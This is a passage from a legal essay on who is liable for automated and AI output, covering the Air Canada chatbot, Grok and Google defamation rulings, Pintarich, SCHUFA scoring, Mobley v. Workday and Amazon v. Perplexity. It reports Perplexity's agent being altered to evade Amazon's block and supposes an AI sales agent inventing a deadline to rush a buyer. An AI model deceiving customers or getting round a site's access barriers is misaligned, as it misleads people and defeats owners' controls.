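How Article 8 would have applied in *Quoine* is less clear. Pulsar had never contemplated trading at such prices, so it could argue that it met the first condition. Whether it met the second depends on when B2C2 had to know that something was wrong. During the night, nobody at B2C2 had reason to know this, but by 6:15 in the morning it was obvious. The article does not specify a time, so a court would still have to choose between the majority's approach and Mance's.

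Businesses can avoid some of this by agreeing on the answer in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a project to draft standard terms for companies that contract through automated systems. The European Law Institute has not yet adopted the terms. Such terms would not help people without a contract, such as the teacher who broke her wrist in the evacuation or someone about whom a chatbot spreads a falsehood.

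### The chatbot that misdescribed a refund

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there said that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already traveled. Its answer linked to a page on the same website that said they could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

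In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is his wording, not the airline's. Employers are routinely liable for what their staff tell customers, so the argument would have been remarkable even if a human employee had given the advice.

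Rivers rejected Air Canada's argument without needing a theory of artificial intelligence. He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and its wrong answer like a wrong sentence on any other page. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the decision, describes it as an incremental development of earlier law about pre-programmed tools. The decision may not have developed that law at all. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, and if the chatbot only retrieved answers that an employee had written, it was itself a pre-programmed tool.

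The statement was Air Canada's, but that alone did not make the airline liable. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company failed to take reasonable care to be accurate and that the customer reasonably relied on what it said. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, though he did not discuss how it had tested the chatbot. He rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere, because the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

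A company with a generative chatbot might have a better defense if it could show that it had tested the system extensively, corrected every error it found and still could not have predicted this one. The Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care can mean when the deployer cannot reliably predict the system's behavior. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. Negligence law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. An airline can expect its chatbot to get some policies wrong, even if it cannot know which ones. This argument answers the claim that the error was unforeseeable, but it does not settle how much testing is enough.

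### Making a machine's words one's own

Two German courts have gone further than Rivers in explaining why a machine's statement belongs to a company. In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organizations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

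On September 23 the regional court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop spreading the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. LG Hamburg (2025) held that xAI was responsible for what Grok posted because it operated the account. It added that xAI had "in any event" made the statements its own by presenting them on the account. The court did not accept that people discount a post because an AI system wrote it. Grok describes its answers as based on facts, so users may give them particular weight.

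The court therefore held that xAI had made the statement its own, but it devoted only one sentence to the point. It was issuing an interim order without a hearing, and xAI had submitted nothing on whether the claim was true. The doctrine also fits the case slightly awkwardly, because German courts use it for website operators who adopt someone else's content, and Grok is not a separate legal person. The words "in any event" may mean that the judges saw no need to decide whether the statement had been xAI's from the start.

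A court in Munich decided that question in May 2026. When users searched Google for the name of one of two publishing companies together with the German word for "scam", an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's software, appeared above the results. The overview began with "Yes" and accused the publishers of dishonest practices such as luring customers into subscriptions. The software had apparently confused them with other companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

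Google's defense resembled Perplexity's. It argued that it only displayed other people's information automatically in response to a search, and had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. LG München I (2026) rejected this and held Google directly responsible for most of the statements. The summary used the software's own words, followed its own structure, and contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google had chosen to offer the system, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Much like Rivers, the court was not persuaded by the suggestion that users could check the links.

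The judges also worried about leaving the publishers without protection. The publishers could not sue the websites that Google's software had drawn on, because those websites had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only what was obviously unlawful, a false statement that took some investigation to disprove might stay online with nobody obliged to withdraw it. This argument is a good reason not to treat a new statement as if it were a search result, but it does not prove that Google was the speaker, because it is about the consequences of a rule.

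The reasoning in Munich and British Columbia would not always make the same company responsible. Google built and ran its system and published the output, as xAI did with Grok, but an airline might rent its chatbot from a developer and have little influence over the model. The developer would then look more responsible for a false answer under the Munich court's reasoning about control, while the airline would still be responsible under Rivers's, because the answer appeared on its website. Rivers's rule is better for customers, who know which airline they dealt with but probably don't know who supplied its software.

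None of these rulings required anyone to have known that the statement was false. The German courts could order a company to stop without finding any fault, and Moffatt only had to show carelessness. Fraud would be harder to prove, because it generally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was. Suppose an AI sales agent invents a deadline to hurry a customer into buying, and nobody at the company told it to. The statement is the company's under the reasoning of all three decisions. But to find fraud, a court would need to identify someone with a dishonest state of mind, and the employees may have known no more about the conversation than Boonen knew about his trades.

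## When a computer's output counts as a decision

A computer-generated letter can forgive interest on a tax debt, an automated score can lead a bank to refuse a loan, and screening software can reject a job applicant. Many legal rights begin only once somebody has made a decision, so courts in Australia, the European Union and California have had to rule on whether such output counts as a decision, and whose decision it is. In each case, the organization that produced the output argued that someone else had made the decision or that nobody had made it yet.

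### The tax letter

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich, the Australian taxpayer from the first section, owed the tax office about A$821,000 in tax and about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to forgive the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

In early December the two men spoke by phone. Pintarich blamed a long divorce for his late returns and said he might have to declare bankruptcy. As he remembered it, Celantano told him that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with", and he asked for this in writing to show his bank. Celantano's note of the call instead recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

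The letter went out on December 8. It gave the sum as a "payout figure" that included interest, and the bank lent Pintarich the money after seeing a copy. Celantano later testified that the wording about interest "shouldn't have been in there". He had also believed he needed a superior's approval to forgive more than $75,000, but this was only an internal policy, and he had legal authority to forgive the whole amount. The tax office later refused most of the request, and by August 2015 it was demanding another $361,222.47.

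Pintarich argued before the Federal Court of Australia that the office had already forgiven the interest in its letter and could not reverse that decision. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington agreed with his reading of the letter but ruled against him because their two-part test requires a mental process as well as an outward act. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have until January 30 to pay, but had reached no conclusion about the interest, which the majority treated as a separate matter.

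The test came from an immigration case in which a tribunal member signed his ruling and handed it to the registry, and further submissions arrived later that day. The judges in that case had to decide when the ruling became final. Nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind, so the case offers little guidance on what happens when an official has not. The majority acknowledged this difference but thought the test described decisions accurately in general.

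The tax statute provides a stronger argument for the result. The tax commissioner can forgive interest on a late payment only after being satisfied of certain things, such as that special circumstances make it fair to do so. Parliament presumably wanted an official to consider this before giving up public money, and no official had. The majority mentioned the point as a possible further ground but did not rely on it.

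### Justice Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr accepted that decisions usually involve a mental process, but he thought this might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". Government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. Under some statutes, including the one on registering business names, a computer program's decision is treated as the agency's own.

Kerr would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. People could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, for example, but Celantano had authority over the request, was handling it as part of his job and had deliberately produced the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets back a version with an error in it and signs it without checking.

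Kerr's test would not necessarily hold an agency to every mistake, because some errors make a decision legally invalid and allow the agency to decide again. The tax office chose not to argue invalidity, so Kerr could not rule on it. Treating mistakes as possible grounds of invalidity seems better than the majority's test, because the agency has to identify a legal flaw in the decision and cannot rely only on testimony that its officer was thinking about something else.

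The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and might make people less able to rely on official letters, but it expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this, given how much government work combines people and software, and he seems right. The majority's test also gives agencies a reason not to review their letters, because an agency is bound by a letter that an officer has considered and approved but can disown one that no officer looked at. The person who receives the letter cannot tell whether an officer reviewed it.

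*Pintarich* leaves open the possibility that a computer can make a decision under Australian law. The majority accepted that its general description of a decision might not fit every legal issue, and Parliament can provide otherwise, as it did for business names. From December 10, 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act requires organizations covered by the act to explain certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one. A taxpayer might therefore learn that an agency uses such a program, but the amendment does not determine whether the program's letter binds the agency.

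### A credit score as a decision

European data protection law treats a computer's output as a decision even if no human thought went into it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The lack of human thought is the reason for the protection. There are exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can ask for a human to review the result.

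The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the article to credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the results to lenders. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general account of its method but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, decided whether to grant loans.

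If the court had accepted this, the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. SCHUFA knew the logic but would not have had to explain it, because it had supposedly decided nothing, and the bank, which had made a decision, would not usually know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The judges called this "a lacuna in legal protection", quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* adds that the scoring would also have escaped Article 22's other requirements, although it was automated and significantly affected the applicant.

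The court therefore held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The lender may have its own duties, but Boardman and Lölfing stress in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the credit agency must now comply with Article 22.

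The same score can therefore be a decision at one bank and not at another. If the first bank follows the score automatically and the second has an employee study the whole file, only the first draws strongly on the score. The credit agency calculates it the same way for both and may not know how either uses it. The agency can ask the banks and set conditions in its contracts with them, but the person applying for the loan can do neither.

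### Rejected at 1:50 in the morning

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, which helps employers collect and screen applications. He is Black and over 40, and he has anxiety and depression. According to his complaint, every company turned him down, including one where he already worked as a contractor in a nearly identical role. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

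Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by race, age or disability, and the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday replied that it only sold software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let much of the case go forward. She held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants.

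At the hearing, Lin had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college but hides this from employers. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor could not be liable as an agent, apparently nobody would be.

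Lin also refused to treat software differently from people. In a 1982 case, an appeals court held that a pension administrator could be liable as the employer's agent for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations. She thought an "artificial distinction between software decisionmakers and human decisionmakers" could "potentially gut" the discrimination laws.

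Lin did not make every software company an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker has no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did more than apply the employers' criteria "in a rote way", by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. Many tools will fall between these examples, and it might help to ask who supplied the criteria. An employer that tells a program to require a nursing license has made that choice itself, but a preference the program learned from the vendor's training data is harder to attribute to the employer.

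The order refers at one point to "an automated agent", but the agent that Mobley could sue was Workday, a company. Lin's ruling is therefore compatible with DeMott's view that software cannot be a legal agent. The ruling also uses agency in a slightly unusual way, because agency law usually makes a principal liable for its agent's conduct. Here the agent can be sued for its own part in the hiring, and the employers can still be sued too.

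State of mind still mattered to the claims of intentional discrimination. Lin dismissed them because Mobley had described nothing to suggest that Workday wanted its tools to discriminate, and awareness of their effects would not be enough. A court hearing such a claim would have to look for a person's intent, much as the Singapore judges in *Quoine* looked for the programmer's knowledge. Mobley could continue with claims of disparate impact, which require a practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group but no intention to exclude it. These claims are best suited to cases where a model has picked up a bias nobody wanted.

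### The state of the Workday case

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which other applicants could join Mobley. The policy the applicants had in common was Workday's alleged use of AI recommendations to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", as quoted by Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). According to the court's 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, one tool compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers might give these grades different weight, but Lin did not think this prevented a collective action at that stage. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which happens before any employer makes a choice.

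On June 22, 2026, she refused to dismiss a claim that the software penalizes signs of disability, such as gaps in a work history. She also held that California's discrimination law could apply to jobs and applicants outside the state, because Workday had allegedly directed the screening from its headquarters there. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology considers only qualifications (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

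More than 15,000 people have joined the collective action. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break it up and to reject the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, which it says could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the filings, in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that its customers turn on and configure the features, and that their recruiters choose whom to reject. This fits poorly with a claim on Workday's website, quoted in Mobley's complaint, that the software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward".

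Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not, which may mean the software made little difference. Comparing individual stories is weak evidence either way, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no answer. Comparing rejection rates by age would be more informative, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages.

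Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### A test of minds and a test of functions

The Australian majority asked what had happened in an official's mind, while the European judges and Lin asked what purpose the output served. They differed partly because they were answering different questions. Pintarich had to show that an official had exercised a power that a statute entrusted to his judgment. The European court had to decide which company owed duties to a person with a low score, and Lin had to decide whom a rejected applicant could sue. An official's thoughts are more relevant to Pintarich's case than to the other two.

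The cases also differed because Celantano never meant to send the sentence about interest, while SCHUFA meant to produce its scores and Workday its recommendations. The European court and Lin were therefore dealing with a product's normal output, which is hard to treat as a mistake.

A mental-process test would give strange results in those two cases. If a bank clerk glanced at a low score and refused the loan, she would be the decision-maker, although she contributed almost nothing. If no recruiter was awake at 1:50 in the morning, nobody would have decided to reject Mobley, even though he was denied an interview.

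Under a function test, a court still has to consider what people did, because a recruiter who reads every application and ignores the grades has not delegated the rejections. But the court can look at patterns, such as how often a low grade leads to a rejection. In *Pintarich*, much depended on what Celantano said he had been thinking. His notes and later conduct supported his account, but the taxpayer could not know what Celantano was thinking and had no reason to doubt the letter when he borrowed the money.

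### Who bears the loss

The letter would have saved Pintarich about $318,000, the difference between his total debt and the payout figure. Under the majority's test he bore all of that loss except a small part of the interest, which the tax office later forgave. Kerr pointed out that the bank might suffer too, since it had relied on the letter when it lent the money. Under his approach the public would have borne the loss, unless the tax office could show that the decision was invalid. Kerr's approach seems preferable, because Celantano could have prevented the loss by reading the letter before it went out.

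Pintarich might have done better with contract law or estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on an assurance that another person has relied on. His lawyers raised both arguments only on appeal, after the judges suggested them. The court refused to consider them because the tax office would have presented different evidence if they had been raised at trial.

The European ruling makes the credit agency responsible for explaining and justifying a score, work for which it can charge lenders, but does not by itself compensate anyone. In the Workday case, a function test could make the vendor pay for harm its customers helped cause. Workday can partly protect itself by testing its tools and agreeing with employers on who pays, but it may have little control over how thousands of them configure the software.

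Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut employers have not been able to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated technology, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The law covers scores and recommendations that are a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, a threshold similar to the European court's wording about drawing strongly on a score. The employer remains responsible even if a vendor built the tool, and under Lin's approach the vendor could be responsible as well.

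A function test helps an applicant only if someone can show that the output had a function in her case. Workday argues that, for most of the 15,000 people in the collective action, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. Applicants cannot see whether an employer switched those features on, so they depend on records that Workday and its customers hold. If no such record exists, the applicant may bear the loss under either test.

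## Amazon v. Perplexity: who visits a website when an AI agent does

Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon sued to keep the agent out of its store under the main American anti-hacking statute, which applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without permission. The judges therefore had to decide who accesses Amazon's computers when the agent opens a page there. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the user does. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the statute to an AI agent, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary of the ruling, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

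### How Comet's assistant shops

Comet runs on the user's own computer, as Chrome or Safari does. Suppose a user logs in to Amazon and asks the agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, to find batteries there. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the browser window and sends it to Perplexity's servers with her request. The servers work out the next step, such as typing "AA batteries" into the search box, and send back an instruction. When the Assistant carries it out, the browser requests the search results from Amazon's server, just as it would if she had typed the words herself. The Assistant then takes another screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

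Perplexity's servers choose the steps that Comet's Assistant takes, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Amazon's expert conceded that there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com", according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, an account of Perplexity's appeal brief. Perplexity also says in the brief that the Assistant cannot log in to an account by itself and needs the user's further approval before it buys anything. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), Perplexity said that Comet stores login details only on the user's device.

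Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The comparison with Safari understates what the Assistant does, because Safari fills in a form the user has already opened and does not decide which page to open next.

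### Amazon's complaint and the March injunction

Amazon told Perplexity in August 2025 that AI agents must identify themselves in its store. A "user-agent string" is a line of text that identifies visiting software to a website. Perplexity declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant. On August 19, Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges in its complaint that Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get past the barrier, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

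In a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, Amazon (2025) objected that Comet did not give customers the option to add a product to an existing delivery. It also pointed out that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Amazon sued a few days later, arguing that a trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" was just as unlawful (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon mainly wanted to show people advertisements. Both may be right, since an agent that ignores advertisements costs Amazon money, and an agent inside someone's account is a security risk.

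Amazon relied on a part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or beyond their authorization, and thereby obtains information. A violation is a crime, and the victim can also sue if it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial and generally requires the plaintiff to show that it is likely to win. Chesney sits on the federal court in Northern California that is also hearing the Workday case. She thought the question was close but found "strong evidence" of a violation, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had obtained there.

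Her main authority was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that combined a person's accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, it sent promotional messages through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to others. The court held that the users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. It compared Power to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank, which can then ban him even though he has the friend's permission.

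Chesney likewise reasoned that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argued that she had ignored the one new issue in the case, that the agent acts as the user's delegate. Her order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit put it on hold on March 17, the day it was supposed to start, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

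### Why the Ninth Circuit chose the user

Chesney had focused on whether Perplexity had authorization, but the appeals court first asked whether Perplexity had accessed anything. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision under which accessing a computer means entering it or a part of it.

Smith then considered two ways Perplexity might have entered Amazon's computers. The first was directly, from its own servers. For the technical facts, he drew on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed together with Firefox maker Mozilla and three other organizations. According to the brief, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Smith found this consistent with both parties' accounts, so he ruled out direct entry.

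The second was through the Assistant. Smith wrote that the Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon, because "whoever" means a person, and the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user accessed Amazon with the tool's help. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but these activities "by themselves" did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

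The line about tools and persons is the most quoted part of the opinion, but a court still has to ask who was using the tool. The statutory definition that Smith cited includes corporations, so Perplexity is a person even though the Assistant is not. DeMott's theory, which treats software as an instrument of whoever uses it, does not help much here because two parties were using the Assistant. The user set the task, and Perplexity's servers directed each step. Smith attributed the access to only one of them, although the Supreme Court had accepted in *Aereo* that several people can perform the same television program at once.

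As with the answer engine, the order of events weakens any comparison with *Cablevision*, because Perplexity's servers choose each page after the user makes her request. Perplexity's best answer is that she can watch this happen and must approve any purchase, so she makes the final decision on the step that matters most.

As the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, Smith distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court there had mostly discussed authorization and had assumed, without much analysis, that Power accessed Facebook's servers. He also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal*, in which a federal trial court in California held in 2022 that it was not access for a browser extension to passively collect data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer. Smith acknowledged that the Assistant was more active than the extension, but neither Perplexity's servers nor BrandTotal's communicated directly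 with the website's.

Two further arguments supported Smith's reading. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the defendant. The rule applied to Amazon's civil suit because the same words in the CFAA define both the crime and the civil claim. Smith also thought Amazon's theory could make ordinary customers criminals for helping Perplexity get in. Riley (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI* that one judge had already worried at the June argument about the "unintended consequences" of applying such an old statute to AI.

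Amazon's claim under a similar California statute failed for the same reason, though it was probably the stronger claim. The California statute defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, and it also prohibits causing someone else's unauthorized access. Perplexity's servers send the browser its next instruction, so it is reasonable to say they help cause each request Amazon receives. But the panel held that the two claims "rise and fall together", because the user caused the access.

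The panel limited its holding to the meaning of access under the CFAA and to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com on the evidence so far. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. He also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. The podcast Law Disrupted points out that, because the panel ended its analysis at access, it did not need to decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization, obtained information from Amazon or caused the kind of loss that the CFAA covers.

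### What the two sides wanted, and what happened next

EFF welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates over free speech, had also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The concern is that if a letter from a website's owner could make a customer's use of a browser count as hacking, owners could use the threat of prosecution to control what software people browse with, including ad blockers.

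Amazon also has a reasonable case. It had told Perplexity repeatedly and clearly that it didn't want the Assistant in its store, and a shop can normally turn away a visitor it doesn't trust. In its later dispute with Meta, Amazon pointed out that food delivery apps operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. This is a good argument for giving Amazon some legal remedy, but a weaker one for using a statute that allows prison sentences.

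On August 18 Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10, leaving the ruling in place. That ruling had also found that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

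The case then went back to Judge Chesney's court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that the activity of Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon proved that those servers contact Amazon's, the August ruling would lose much of its factual basis, but Amazon would also have to explain why its expert had conceded that they do not. No decision on the new complaint had appeared by early December 2026.

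### Changing one fact at a time

The panel attributed the visit to the user because her browser contacts Amazon and because she directs the Assistant. Neither fact would be enough alone. Criminals sometimes infect a person's computer with a program that waits for her to log in to her bank and then moves her money on instructions from their server. Only her computer contacts the bank, but nobody would say that she broke in rather than the thieves, because she didn't direct the program. In *Power Ventures*, the users had agreed to what Power did, but Power was still liable.

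Suppose first that Perplexity moved the browser to its own data center and sent the user pictures of the screen. Amazon would then receive requests directly from Perplexity, and *Power Ventures*, which a panel of three judges can distinguish but not overrule, would be the closest precedent. Perplexity could argue that its customer uses a distant browser just as Cablevision's customer used a distant recorder. It could also point out that the court in *Power Ventures* had only assumed that there was access. But the August opinion would give Amazon the better of the argument. (Perplexity's answer engine already fetches articles with the company's own servers, so the ruling is less useful to Perplexity against the newspapers.)

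The user might not notice the change, and in *Aereo* Justice Breyer refused to let a case depend on a technical difference that subscribers could not see. Companies can also design around such a test. Wilson Sonsini advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents use. Many may not want to follow this advice, because agents are moving onto their providers' servers, as the JOLT Digest, published online by Harvard's law and technology journal, observes.

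Where the browser runs has some practical importance. If it runs on the user's laptop, she can stop it by closing the lid. A browser in a data center can keep shopping without her, and it has to stay logged in to her account there, so one security breach could expose many customers at once. These differences are a good reason to regulate the two designs differently, but a less obvious reason to say that she entered Amazon's computers in one case and Perplexity did in the other.

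If the browser stays on her laptop but she tells the Assistant to order dog food on the first of every month, the opinion still supports treating her as the visitor, even if she is asleep when the page opens. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* quotes Smith as describing the Assistant as unable to "operate wholly independently" because it needs the user's direction and instructions from Perplexity's servers. A standing order is still a direction, much like setting cruise control, and in *State v. Baker* a driver who had set cruise control remained responsible for the car's speed.

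The answer should be different if Perplexity wrote the schedule. Suppose Comet opened Amazon every night on thousands of customers' laptops to collect prices for a comparison service. Each request would still come from a customer's browser, but no customer would have asked for it, much as MP3tunes's customers had not asked for album covers. The opinion offers little support for calling these the customers' visits. Smith's words "by themselves" would allow a court to find that Perplexity had done more than receive screenshots and send instructions. California's language about causing access would easily cover these visits.

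Finally, suppose that the Assistant picks the website. The panel described a user who directs it to find an item on Amazon.com, but a user who asks only for cheap batteries leaves the choice of shop to the software. If the Assistant takes her to Amazon, where she already has an account, she can hardly claim that she did not mean to go there. But it might instead log her in to the website of a wholesaler that she has forgotten about and that has banned AI agents. The CFAA requires intentional access, and she did not, in any ordinary sense, intend to visit the wholesaler's website.

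A court could say that she intended to visit whatever shops the task required, that Perplexity made the visit because its servers chose the destination, or that nobody intentionally accessed the wholesaler's computer. The August opinion leaves the question open, since its holding covers only Amazon.com and this record. The third answer would be acceptable for a shopping trip, because the intent requirement exists partly to protect people who end up somewhere by mistake. It would be much less acceptable for the intrusions that AI agents have already carried out without any user's request.

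### Where the ruling leaves users

The panel wanted to protect users from criminal liability, but it tried to do so by holding that users are the ones accessing Amazon. Eric Goldman, a law professor, published McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on his blog. In comments below the post, he asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against users.

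Such a claim would probably fail against an ordinary customer. Under *Van Buren*, a person exceeds her authorized access only if she enters parts of a computer that are off limits to her, so entering a permitted part for an improper purpose does not count. A customer who types in her own password and has an agent open her own Amazon account has not entered a part that is off limits. Her defense would be weaker if Amazon closed her account or wrote to her personally to withdraw permission, as Facebook wrote to Power, and she continued anyway.

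The user faces more legal risk under contract law. In a footnote, the panel said that its ruling did not prevent Amazon from regulating its users' access through its terms of service. Amazon took this approach when it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the day before it filed the amended complaint against Perplexity. In a message, Amazon told people who sent Muse to its store that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use that customers had agreed to. Meta had refused Amazon's request to remove the store from Muse.

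Amazon cannot use the same conditions directly against Perplexity, because it has acknowledged that they bind only its users. It would have to argue something like tortious interference, a claim that a defendant wrongfully disrupted someone else's contract. LinkedIn could use its user agreement directly against hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn's public profiles. LinkedIn was losing to hiQ under the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but the trial court later found that hiQ had breached the agreement. Ropes & Gray reports that the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

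Goldman sees problems whichever way courts rule. If websites could enforce every restriction in their terms, people would run legal risks by doing ordinary things online without first checking whether they had permission. But Amazon had made its wishes unmistakable, and server owners need some way to keep out visitors who may harm them. For customers, the most likely penalty is a closed account, which is much better than a criminal charge but could be serious for someone with years of digital purchases on it.

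### Getting past a particular barrier

Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what agent providers do to help their users. If a provider crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line," the law would treat the provider as the one acting. As a comparison, he cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. As he understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman worries that such an unclear line will lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive lawsuits.

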